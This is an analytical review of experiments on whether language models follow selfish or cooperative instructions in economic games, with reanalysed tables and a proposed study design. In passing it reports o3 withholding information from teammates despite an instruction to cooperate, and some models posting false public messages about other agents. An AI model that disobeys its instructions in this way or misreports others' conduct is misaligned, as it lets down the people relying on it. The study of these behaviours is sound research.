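Let d be a model's default cooperation rate, s its rate under a selfish instruction and c its rate under a cooperative one, all between 0 and 1. Let bₛ and b꜀ be the cooperation rates of players who pursue the selfish and cooperative goals perfectly against the same partner.

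| Measure | Selfish instruction | Cooperative instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Shift from the default | s − d | c − d |
| Distance left to the extreme | s | 1 − c |
| Share of the available distance covered | (d − s)/d | (c − d)/(1 − d) |
| Distance from the best reply | difference between s and bₛ | difference between c and b꜀ |

The shift measures how much the instruction changed the model's behavior, but it can't be large if the default is already near the extreme. The distance left doesn't account for the default, so it can attribute cooperation to the instruction that was there anyway. The share covered corrects for both problems but becomes unstable when the default is near the extreme. Only the distance from the best reply takes into account what the model was told to do.

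In *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024) built a similar index for personality traits and tested it on six small open models. They divided each shift by the full width of the scale, so for a cooperation rate, which runs from 0 to 1, their index would equal the shift itself. The models generally shifted more when steered away from a trait than when steered towards it. However, the traits included psychopathy as well as agreeableness, so moving away from a trait didn't always mean becoming more selfish.

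### The measures applied to GPT-3.5

The averages from Phelps and Russell's six-round games give these results, with the control group's 0.56 as the default rate:

| Instruction | Cooperation rate | Shift | Distance left | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | 0.34 | −0.22 | 0.34 | 39% |
| Selfish | 0.41 | −0.15 | 0.41 | 27% |
| Cooperative | 0.62 | +0.06 | 0.38 | 14% |
| Altruistic | 0.67 | +0.11 | 0.33 | 25% |

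The selfish roles changed GPT-3.5's behaviour more than twice as much as the cooperative roles did, and covered about twice the share of the available distance. Competitive roles also covered more of it than altruistic ones. By these measures, the model followed selfish instructions more faithfully than cooperative ones. The distance left, taken alone, would suggest that it followed the selfish roles slightly less well.

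The reversal depends on the default rate, d. The two shares are equal when d = s/(s + 1 − c), which is 0.41/0.79, or 0.52. If the default rate were lower than that, the cooperative roles would have covered the larger share. Because of missing games alone, the control group's rate could be anywhere between 0.48 and 0.63, so these data don't establish an asymmetry in either direction.

The selfish group's average cooperation rate was close to the 42% of an ideal selfish player, but measured for each partner separately, its rate differed from the best reply by about 40 percentage points on average.

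How faithfully the cooperative group followed its instructions depends on what "cooperative" means. If it means maximizing combined earnings, the group should have cooperated in every round with all four scripted partners, and it fell 38 percentage points short. But Phelps and Russell expected cooperative players to behave roughly like tit-for-tat. Over six rounds, tit-for-tat cooperates once with an unconditional defector, three times with a tit-for-tat partner that opens with defection, and six times with each of the other two. That is 16 of 24 moves, or 67%, only 5 points above the group's average.

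This close match is also misleading, because the cooperative group cooperated about as often with unconditional defectors as with tit-for-tat partners that opened with defection. A tit-for-tat player would have treated the two kinds of partner differently.

### Defaults near the ceiling

Zúñiga Bolívar collected cooperative, aggressive and neutral strategies from four newer models. The neutral strategies show that comparing the other two is unfair, although the asymmetry between them seems strong. Against cooperative opponents, the cooperative strategies cooperated in at least 99% of moves, while the aggressive ones still cooperated in up to 63%.

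| Model | Neutral rate | Aggressive rate | Share covered, aggressive | Cooperative rate | Share covered, cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.3% | 29.7% | 70% | 99.1% | −29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100.0% | 8.7% | 91% | 100.0% | Undefined |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.9% | 62.9% | 37% | 99.9% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 94.0% | 2.5% | 97% | 100.0% | 100% |

A model that ignored the cooperative instruction completely would still have cooperated in at least 94% of moves, so the results can hardly show whether the instruction was followed. Claude's share of −29% comes from a 0.2-point drop in cooperation where the largest possible rise was 0.7 points, which is too small a range to be meaningful. Only GPT-5.4 Mini had enough room to increase its cooperation for the effect to be measured, and it followed both instructions almost completely.

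Against aggressive strategies, the cooperative instruction looks useless instead. GPT-5.4 Mini's neutral strategies cooperated with these opponents in 2.4% of moves and its cooperative ones in 2.6%, even though there was plenty of room to cooperate more. The other three models' cooperative strategies also cooperated with aggressive opponents about as often as their neutral ones did.

### What a cooperative player owes a defector

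In all four models, the cooperative strategies' cooperation rate against aggressive opponents was within about 0.1 percentage points of the rate at which those opponents cooperated with them. The cooperative strategies seem to have been reciprocating. It would be wrong to call that disobedience, because a player who cooperates with anyone willing to cooperate, and stops when the other player defects, is cooperative in the ordinary sense.

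A selfish instruction leaves less freedom than a cooperative one, since it rules out all cooperation with a partner whose moves are fixed in advance. A cooperative instruction leaves open how to treat a partner who always defects. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating with that partner rather than defecting raises the two players' combined score from 2 to 5 points a round, but the partner gets all 5.

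A fairer comparison counts only moves that the instruction clearly rules out. Under a cooperative instruction, these are unprovoked defections, such as defecting in round one or against a partner that has always cooperated. Under a selfish instruction, they are cooperative moves that cannot raise the player's own total. The experimenter can divide each count by the number of moves where that mistake was possible, then compare the two error rates.

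### Two instructions without a default

Many experiments have no neutral condition, so they can't support even the simpler measures. The persona effect, c − s, is the sum of two changes, (c − d) + (d − s). Because the default, d, cancels out, the effect doesn't show how much of it came from each instruction. This is true whether the effect is positive or, like Qwen's in the game with penalties, negative.

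This design is still common. In *When Numbers Start Talking* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2026), four models played 26,880 games, and every agent had either a cooperative or a selfish personality. The baseline was a game without messages between the agents, which suited the paper's question about communication but doesn't show how often the models cooperate without an assigned personality.

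One of their four games, the Harmony game, would still be a useful check on selfish instructions. Cooperating earns a player 5 points instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 2 instead of 1 if the other player defects, so a selfish player should cooperate. If a model told to be selfish defects in this game, it is probably treating "selfish" as another word for "defect".

### Tests that include both instructions

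Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, came close to a fair test. They asked Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to divide 100 units of money with an anonymous recipient. The generous and selfish prompts differed by one word, and a neutral prompt assigned no persona. The model gave away 46.4% of the money under the neutral prompt, 49.1% when told to be generous and 22.1% when told to be selfish.

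The selfish word therefore moved the model 52% of the way to giving nothing, while the generous word moved it only 5% of the way to giving everything. But few people think generosity requires giving away all your money. If an equal split is generous enough, the generous word moved the model 75% of the way there. Zhang and colleagues found similar patterns with other matched pairs of prompts, but the result comes from one small model and a single decision.

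The older trust games by Ou and colleagues also had a condition with no persona, in which the models sent about half their points. The next table shows how far each instruction moved the models from their default behavior in the one-shot game, as a share of the furthest they could have moved. It uses 50% as the default for every sender, and some of the receivers' rates are derived from published comparisons with people.

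| Model | Selfish sender | Unselfish sender | Selfish receiver | Unselfish receiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bard | 2% | 32% | 37% | 14% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 54% | 46% | 78% | 26% |
| Claude | 60% | 74% | 100% | 19% |

Bard and Claude followed the selfish instruction less fully than the unselfish one when they played as senders. But all three models followed the selfish instruction more fully when they played as receivers, even though the instructions were worded the same way in both roles.

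Part of the reason is again the choice of extreme, because the receivers' shares assume that a perfectly unselfish receiver returns everything it holds. A receiver aiming for both players to end with equal amounts would return between a third and a half, depending on how much the sender sent. The unselfish models returned 37% to 50%, so they may have followed the instruction faithfully but interpreted it as asking for equal outcomes.

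*Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (Yadav, Lan and colleagues, 2025) compared greedy, fair and selfless agents in 2,700 bargaining games with six models. A proposer suggested how to split $10, and a responder accepted or rejected the offer. They had up to five rounds to agree, and both got nothing if they didn't. The agents also named the strategy behind each move.

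Greedy proposers chose a greedy opening strategy in 896 of 899 games, while selfless proposers chose a generous one in 740 of 899, so the models followed the greedy instruction more reliably when choosing a strategy. They then carried out both strategies too mildly. The researchers expected greedy proposers to ask for at least 7 dollars and selfless proposers to keep at most 3. In their statistical model, greedy and selfless proposers missed these targets by practically the same amount, 62 and 58 cents more than fair proposers missed theirs.

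These targets are only rough standards of obedience. A greedy proposer has a good reason to ask for less than it wants, since the responder can reject the offer. The study also had no neutral condition, because "fair" is an instruction too. Still, the results don't suggest that the models followed greedy instructions less faithfully than selfless ones.

### Selfish characters in fiction

The clearest support for the claimed asymmetry comes from outside games. *Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) had models play 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels. Another language model scored each performance by looking for inconsistencies with the character's traits. The average score was 3.21 for moral paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. The largest drop was between the flawed but good characters and the egoists.

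That drop of 0.43 points amounts to less than one extra minor inconsistency per egoist on average, since the scoring formula deducts 0.6 points for a single inconsistency of the mildest kind. Yi and colleagues also found that models often replaced subtle malice with crude aggression, which lowers the acting score but would hardly make a player cooperate more. The study is good evidence that models write selfish characters less convincingly, but weak evidence that they would refuse to defect.

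### Failing to help when help is free

Models can fail to follow cooperative instructions even when they lose nothing by obeying them. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) put ten copies of a model in a simulated company for 20 rounds. Each agent always had two tasks, and each task required four pieces of information that other agents might hold. Agents could request and send pieces without limit, and a sender kept its own copy. The prompt told every agent to maximise the company's total revenue and to cooperate.

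Agents earned revenue only from the tasks they submitted, so sending information neither helped nor hurt the sender. A selfish agent would therefore have no reason to answer or refuse a request, while one that obeyed the instruction to help the group would answer every request. The researchers call this difference between incentive and instruction the instruction-utility gap.

To test whether the models were unwilling to cooperate or unable to, the researchers automated one half of the exchange at a time. In one version, a program requested every missing piece, and the models decided what to send. In the other, the program answered every request truthfully. The table shows the number of tasks completed as a percentage of the number completed by a simple, fully cooperative program.

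| Model | No automation | Automatic requests | Automatic answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

OpenAI's o3, o3-mini and GPT-5 Mini did very well when the program answered requests on their behalf and very badly when they had to answer requests themselves. The researchers conclude that these models withheld information despite the instruction. In support of this, about 39% of o3's private notes contained language about withholding or bargaining, compared with none of the notes by Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.

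But the percentages probably exaggerate the unwillingness. Automatic requests should only have made the work easier, yet o3-mini's output fell from 50% to 17%, so the number of requests may have confused it. With automatic requests, o3 also submitted only 43% of the tasks for which it had all the information, and withholding can't explain that. Refusing some requests also blocks a larger share of tasks, because each task needs four pieces of information. In that version o3 answered 62% of requests, and if it had chosen those at random, all four pieces for a task would have arrived only about 14% of the time.

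Misunderstanding may also have played a part. In one note, o3 wrote that it would wait before sending anything "so I can retain what I need", although it would have kept its copy after sending. A bonus of $1,000 per piece sent, a tenth of the value of a task, raised its output from 34 tasks to 100. o3 may have given more weight to its own revenue than the instruction allowed, or the bonus may have made the value of sharing clearer.

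The experiment had no neutral or selfish condition, so it can't show which kind of instruction these models follow better, but it does show that they also fall short of instructions that aren't selfish.

### A design that would settle the question

The best design would make the two instructions symmetric, so that the result would not depend on the choice of measure. This requires suitable payoffs, partners and wording, and a default cooperation rate near 50%.

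Payoffs of T = 3, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0 work well because they make the incentive to follow a selfish instruction equal to the incentive to follow an instruction to maximize the combined score. Whatever the partner does, cooperating lowers the player's own score by 1 point and raises the partner's by 2, so the combined score rises by 1. In a public goods game with n players, a multiplier of 2n/(n + 1) has the same effect. For four players, this is 1.6, the multiplier used in several of the experiments above.

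The main partners should be one that always cooperates and one that always defects, and the prompt should state that nothing the player does will change the partner's moves. With either partner, the best cooperation rate is then 0% for maximizing the player's own score and 100% for maximizing the combined score. A tit-for-tat partner belongs in a separate condition, which tests whether selfish players cooperate when doing so raises their own score and whether cooperative players forgive defections.

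The selfish and cooperative prompts should differ only in whether the goal is to finish with as many points as possible "for yourself" or "for both players together." Each pair needs several paraphrases.

The default cooperation rate will need adjusting for each model, because the defaults Affonso measured varied widely. It is better to do this by changing the background story, since changing the payoffs would upset the balance between the instructions. The story should then stay the same under all three prompts. The default should be near 50% with each partner separately, because a model that always cooperates with the cooperator and never with the defector averages 50% but cannot cooperate more with the first or less with the second. If a model gives the same answer every time, the public goods game may work better, because contributions can take intermediate values.

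When the default cooperation rate is 50% and the targets are 0% and 100%, all four measures rank the instructions the same way. The experimenter can then calculate c + s − 2d, where c, s and d are the cooperation rates under the cooperative, selfish and neutral instructions. The result is positive if the cooperative instruction shifted the model further than the selfish one. Because d counts twice, the neutral condition should have twice as many games. With 1,000 single-round games per instruction and 2,000 neutral ones, the standard error is at most about 3 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a difference of 10 points.

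The test should include small and large models from several developers. If selfish instructions are harder to follow, the difference should be positive for most models and paraphrases. It should also remain after the experimenter excludes models that fail questions about the payoffs or defect in the Harmony game when told to maximise their own points.

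## Finding out why cooperation remains

A model told to play selfishly may keep cooperating for at least four reasons. Cooperating may increase its own payoff, because the partner reciprocates. Training may have given it a tendency to cooperate that the instruction only partly overrides. It may recognise the game and follow textbook advice, such as playing tit-for-tat. Or it may have misunderstood the rules or its role. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

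| Explanation | Partner that always defects | Known last round | Same payoffs, unfamiliar story and labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity for its own payoff | Stops cooperating after a round or two | Defects | No change |
| Disposition left by training | Keeps cooperating | Keeps cooperating | Little change |
| Textbook advice | Cooperates once, then defects | Depends on the advice | Cooperation changes |
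| Confusion | Cooperates about as often as with other partners | Same as earlier rounds | Could change either way |

No single test is enough to show why a model still cooperates. A model disposed towards fairness might stop cooperating with a defector, as a selfish one would, but it would still cooperate in the last round with a partner that had always cooperated. A model with such a disposition and a model that is confused about the game can behave alike in the first two tests. Asking about the payoffs helps to tell them apart, and so does increasing the payoff a player gives up by cooperating, since a kind player that understands the game should respond to that change.

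### Gossip among selfish agents

Reciprocity can also work between strangers, if people help those who are known to have helped others. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* with nine copies of a model. Their prompt was unusually explicit about selfishness: "your utility function is only your own expected payoff". In each of 36 rounds, one agent could give up 1 point so that another agent received 5. No pair met twice, and agents alternated between giving and receiving.

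Without gossip, nobody else learns what a donor did, so a selfish donor should never give. With gossip, the recipient posts a public message about the donor. Suppose agents refuse to help anyone reported for defecting, and a point in the next round is worth γ points now (γ is the discount factor). A donor who keeps giving then expects

−1 + 5γ − γ² + 5γ³ − … = (5γ − 1)/(1 − γ²).

This is positive when γ is above 0.2. Below that, or in a game with a known last round, a selfish donor should give nothing. The table shows the percentage of decisions in which donors gave.

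| Model | No gossip, γ = 0.99 | Gossip, γ = 0.1 | Gossip, γ = 0.5 | Gossip, γ = 0.99 | Gossip, known last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1, reasoning | 0 | 0 | 80 | 100 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 0 | 1 | 97 | 98 | 2 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0 | 4 | 36 | 69 | 0 |
| Kimi K2 | 0 | 52 | 65 | 73 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, no reasoning | 0 | 27 | 90 | 94 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 24 | 1 | 94 | 54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8 | 50 | 62 | 60 | 0 |
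| GPT-4o Mini | 36 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 96 |

DeepSeek with reasoning and o4-mini cooperated nearly always when it could benefit them and almost never otherwise. An experimenter who saw only their cooperation rates of 98% to 100% with gossip might have concluded that they were ignoring the instruction to play selfishly. GPT-4o Mini gave nearly every time with gossip, including in the two settings where giving could not benefit it. Reciprocity can't explain why it also cooperated in 91% of moves in a version where both strangers moved at once and there was no gossip.

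Each figure comes from five games with a total of 180 decisions, and some of the mid-range rates have standard errors above 20 percentage points. The prompts also seem to have included a game theory hint to use backward induction when the last round was known. In open-ended games with gossip, o4-mini and DeepSeek with reasoning still cooperated 100% of the time without the hint, but Zhu and colleagues report no such check for games with a known end. The near-zero rates in the last column may therefore be partly due to the hint.

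Models' default cooperation also often persists when they have less to gain from it. People in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* cooperated about half as often when their partners kept changing as when they stayed the same. Gemma's rate fell only from 93% to 88%, Qwen's stayed at 100%, and Phi's rose from 28% to 50%. If these models had cooperated to keep a useful partner, their rates should have fallen much more.

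### What training leaves behind

Many chat models cooperate by default. In *M-CARE*, Jeong (2026) had copies of several models play a prisoner's dilemma with an 85% chance of another round. Claude Sonnet, Mistral 7B and EXAONE 3.5 8B cooperated in every round, Claude Haiku 4.5 in about 95% of moves, and Llama 3.1 8B in about 71%. When Jeong told one Haiku player to "Win first, be aggressive, be decisive" and the other to defend solidly and never lose, cooperation fell to about 20%.

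Each condition had only ten matches. Llama's published percentages fit a total of just 53 rounds, and rounds within a match aren't independent. A model that stopped cooperating in a quarter of its matches would still have about a 6% chance of never doing so in ten. An 85% chance of another round is also high enough to make cooperating with a reciprocating partner worthwhile, although Jeong calls the cooperative default strategically suboptimal. These defaults are therefore weak evidence of a disposition to cooperate.

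Comparing a model before and after the later stages of training is a more direct test. Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) did this in *Coopshift* for seven families of open models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Each family had a pretrained base version, a version trained further on example conversations, and a version then trained on preferences or rewards. Copies of each version played 200 rounds under a prompt that gave them a long-run payoff goal and a 99% chance of another round.

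Models from later training stages cooperated less. In a three-player donation game, base models cooperated in 53% to 54% of moves on average, and the final versions in 9% to 12%. In a public goods game, the averages were 57% to 60% for base models and 31% to 42% for the final versions. These figures are for prompts that showed up to forty past rounds. Showing forty rounds instead of two lowered cooperation by about 11 percentage points in the final versions, but by only about 1 point in base models.

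This seems to contradict Li and Shirado's suggestion that later training favours cooperation. But the base models still cooperated about 50% of the time in the donation game when the group's gain from each donation shrank from 2.4 times the cost to 1.1 times, so they may have been choosing almost at random. Every prompt also gave a payoff goal, so tuned models might cooperate less simply because they follow instructions better. If so, they did badly at that goal, since lower cooperation also meant lower average earnings in both games.

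Tuning might change how inclined a model is to cooperate, or how well it follows instructions. To tell these apart, an experimenter would have to give both the base and tuned versions a neutral prompt and a selfish one. Liu and colleagues used only one kind of goal, and Jeong planned to compare base and tuned models but had not done so. Base models would probably need worked examples in the prompt and questions to check that they understood the game.

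### Steering a model from the inside

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers. Researchers can look for a pattern in these numbers that correlates with generous choices, then strengthen or weaken it while the model answers. This method, called steering, can show that the pattern influences the model's choices.

Llama 3.1 8B gave away 49.1% of its money under Zhang and colleagues' generous prompt and 22.1% under their selfish one. They found 2,048 internal features, a tiny fraction of the total, that differed between the two prompts. When they kept the generous prompt but set 328 of these features to their values under the selfish prompt, giving fell by 10.3 percentage points. The same change to randomly chosen features from the rest of the set lowered it by 0.6 points.

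The researchers then built a single steering direction from the features and tested it in other games with a neutral prompt. In a trust game, the model normally invested 16.4% of its money. Steering it towards generosity raised this to 43.2%, and steering it towards selfishness lowered it to 2.8%. Contributions to a public good rose and fell in the same way, while answers to three reasoning puzzles hardly changed.

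So part of the instruction's effect passes through features that also matter in other games. But this doesn't explain why the model still gave away 22.1% when told to be selfish. A direct test would be to keep the selfish prompt and steer the model further towards selfishness. If giving fell to zero while the model still answered questions about the rules correctly, those features would plausibly be the source of the remaining generosity. Even then, steering might have outweighed whatever normally causes the giving without removing it.

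Adding scripted partners would help in experiments on repeated games. *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering* (2025) has a suitable design, in which a steered Mistral model plays ten rounds against partners that always defect, always cooperate or choose at random. Giving the model a selfish prompt in that design would show whether steering removes cooperation that can't raise the model's score.

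### A response to the word "cooperate"

Steering has also been useful for studying recognised games. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026), copies of four open models played a prisoner's dilemma for 50 rounds. Llama-3-70B and two Qwen2.5 models cooperated in every round when they answered without reasoning, even though the prompt stated that mutual defection was the equilibrium. Llama-3-8B defected almost every time.

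The researchers then estimated what the small Llama would answer if processing stopped at each of its 32 layers. Defection was more likely than cooperation at the early and middle layers. The probability of cooperating rose to 95% at a late layer, then fell to 39% at the last. By changing the strength of one internal direction at one layer, the researchers could move the choice smoothly from certain defection to near-certain cooperation. This shows that the choice can be controlled, but not how a selfish instruction affects it, because they didn't compare selfish and neutral instructions.

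Changing the prompt produced the most useful evidence about why some cooperation remains. The larger models still cooperated constantly when the prompt omitted the game's name or rescaled the payoffs, but they no longer did so when neutral labels replaced the words "Cooperate" and "Defect". In 48 games with random payoffs and neutral labels, no model cooperated constantly in any dilemma.

If the models cooperated because of a general disposition to help, they should have kept cooperating under the new labels, as long as the payoffs still showed who gained. It is harder to rule out that they were following textbook advice, because "Cooperate" and "Defect" identify the prisoner's dilemma almost as clearly as its name does. Swapping the two words would help, because a model that picks "Cooperate" even when the payoffs make it the selfish move is responding to the word.

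Neutral labels didn't make the models good selfish players either. The larger Qwen model played close to an equilibrium in 42% of the random games, the small Llama in 8% and the large Llama in none. Neutral labels can therefore remove cooperation that depended on familiar words but leave the model confused about how to play.

### Less giving with more reasoning

If cooperation is a quick response to familiar words or to a social situation, reasoning before answering might override it. Besides the prisoner's dilemma, Li and Shirado had each model play 100 single-round trials of the public goods game and the dictator game, again without telling it to be selfish.

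| Models, without and with reasoning | Contributed to the public good | Average share given in the dictator game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, o1 | 96%, 20% | 50%, 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking | 100%, 2% | 47%, 30% |
| DeepSeek V3, R1 | 23%, 0% | 49%, 28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without and with extended thinking | 99%, 93% | 41%, 32% |

The dictator game has no partner to influence and almost no rules to misunderstand, so these reasoning models' lower giving there can't come from better strategy. It suggests they were somewhat less generous, though they still gave away 28% to 42%.

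Li and Shirado also had groups of four, made up of GPT-4o, o1 or both, play ten rounds of the public goods game. Groups of o1 contributed about 20% of the time throughout and earned 740 points on average, compared with 3,932 for groups of GPT-4o. In groups with two of each, o1 started contributing more and GPT-4o less, and the overall rate ended below 50%. Within mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o, but groups with more copies of o1 earned less.

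In a separate test, GPT-4o's contributions fell when it had to work through several steps before deciding. But GPT-4o had written the steps itself, and in one published example the last step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest". A step like that works as an instruction to play selfishly, so reasoning alone may not explain the fall. In a second test, which avoided this problem, the model had to reconsider its first decision, and cooperation fell by 58%.

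In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap in a more complex game with no stated goal. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds with 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6. In every round, each player first chose between a group whose members could spend tokens to reward or punish one another and a group without sanctions. Models without explicit reasoning contributed 13.7 to 18.7 tokens on average, while reasoning models contributed 5.4 to 12.6.

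However, o3-mini contributed more as its reasoning effort increased, averaging 9.3 tokens at low effort, 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. Players could reward contributors or punish free-riders, so some contributions may have been in a player's own interest. The experiment shows that default behavior differs between these models, but it can't distinguish generosity from an attempt to earn rewards.

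### Calculating one round at a time

Some reasoning models defect because they mistakenly analyse a single round instead of the repeated game. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) told small open models to maximise their total score over 30 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Qwen3-8B often reasoned that if its partner cooperates with probability p, cooperating earns 3p and defecting earns 5p + (1 − p), or 4p + 1. Since 4p + 1 is always larger, it defected.

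The arithmetic is correct for one round, but it treats p as fixed. One of the scripted partners always cooperated after the model cooperated, but only 8% or 15% of the time after the model defected. A player that always cooperates with this partner earns 3 points a round, while one that always defects earns about 1.6.

Jung and colleagues then added a reminder that the best choice for a single round may not give the highest total. Qwen3-8B cooperated much more steadily with generous partners after this change, and the gap between its cooperation rates with generous and extortionate partners grew from 53 to 80 percentage points. The reminder hardly changed the behavior of Llama 3.1 8B, which doesn't reason before answering.

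Jung and colleagues treat a large gap as a sign of healthy reciprocity, because people also punish extortionate partners. But punishing them is still a mistake for a player whose only goal is points. The milder extortionate partner never cooperated after the model defected, but usually did after the model cooperated. I estimate from the published probabilities that constant cooperation with this partner would earn about 2.5 points a round, and constant defection about 1. Even with the reminder, Qwen3-8B soon stopped cooperating with extortionate partners, so it was still giving up points.

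Short-sightedness can't explain why models still cooperate when told to play selfishly, because ignoring future rounds leads a model to defect. But it can make a model appear to follow the instruction when we count its cooperative moves, and the same model could cooperate more if it planned better.

### Using written reasons as evidence

A model's written reasoning is a good source of ideas about why it cooperated, but it needs checking against the model's behaviour. In the gossip experiments, GPT-4o Mini wrote that cooperating would maximise its expected payoff in the long run, which could be true at a discount factor of 0.99. But the model also gave every time at 0.1, where that would be false, so the stated motive probably doesn't explain its behaviour.

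There was better evidence for the reasons o4-mini gave. When recipients could send only a 0 or a 1 and nobody had agreed what these meant, o4-mini wrote that such signals couldn't reward it for cooperating. It gave to the recipient in 20% of decisions, but in 99% when the prompt explained that 1 meant approval. This change is much stronger evidence than the explanation alone, because it shows that the fact the model mentioned affected its decisions.

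Some of the models' written statements were wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite publicly thanked a donor for cooperating when the donor had defected, and Qwen3 235B condemned a donor who had cooperated. A false message could be a lie or a misreading, and we can't always tell which from the words alone. Jeong also leaves open whether a model's account of its own behaviour reflects self-knowledge or is an explanation made up afterwards.

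An experimenter should therefore change the fact on which a model's stated reason for cooperating depends. If the stated reason is to protect its reputation, the experimenter can make the model's moves private. If it is the hope of future cooperation, the experimenter can tell the model that this is the last round. If the model still cooperates after the change, the stated reason isn't a good explanation of its choice.

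### Which explanation fits which result

Reciprocity best explains the cooperation of o4-mini and DeepSeek with reasoning in the gossip games. It also fits Llama 3.3 in the experiment by Pal and colleagues, where the model played grim trigger when told to maximise its own points. It fits GPT-5 less well, because GPT-5's strategy in that experiment returned to cooperation after mutual defection, so it would keep giving points to a partner that always defects.

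GPT-4o Mini most likely cooperates because it is disposed to. It cooperated with strangers under an explicitly selfish prompt, and in a different experiment it cooperated 96% of the time in matches that would probably end after one round. It would still be worth asking the model questions about the payoffs, since a model can misunderstand a game in the same way every time.

Confusion explains Qwen3 235B's cooperation better than a cooperative disposition does. The model cooperated in 77% of moves when it was given a one-line selfish trait and the payoffs were penalties. In the gossip study, where the payoffs were gains and the prompt spelled out what "selfish" meant, a Qwen3 235B model chose to give at most 4% of the time when giving couldn't raise its own payoff. A strong cooperative disposition should have led to more giving there too.

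Confusion is also the more likely explanation for GPT-3.5. It kept nearly all the money in the dictator game when given selfish roles, but in the dilemma it treated an unconditional defector almost the same as a partner that would have reciprocated. Llama 3.1 8B kept giving money in the dictator game even when told to be selfish. Either it is disposed to give or it interprets "selfish" mildly, and telling it to keep as much money as possible would help show which.

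These results can all be explained without textbook advice, although few experiments have properly tested its role. Claude Haiku 4.5's remaining 20% cooperation under aggressive and defensive instructions is also unexplained. When an aggressive Haiku played an uninstructed Claude Sonnet, which reciprocated, both cooperated in 46 rounds and both defected in 56. Haiku may have cooperated because that raised its payoff, or because the instruction only partly overrode its default. Having Haiku play ten rounds against a partner that always defects, with the end announced in advance, would be an easy way to start finding out which.
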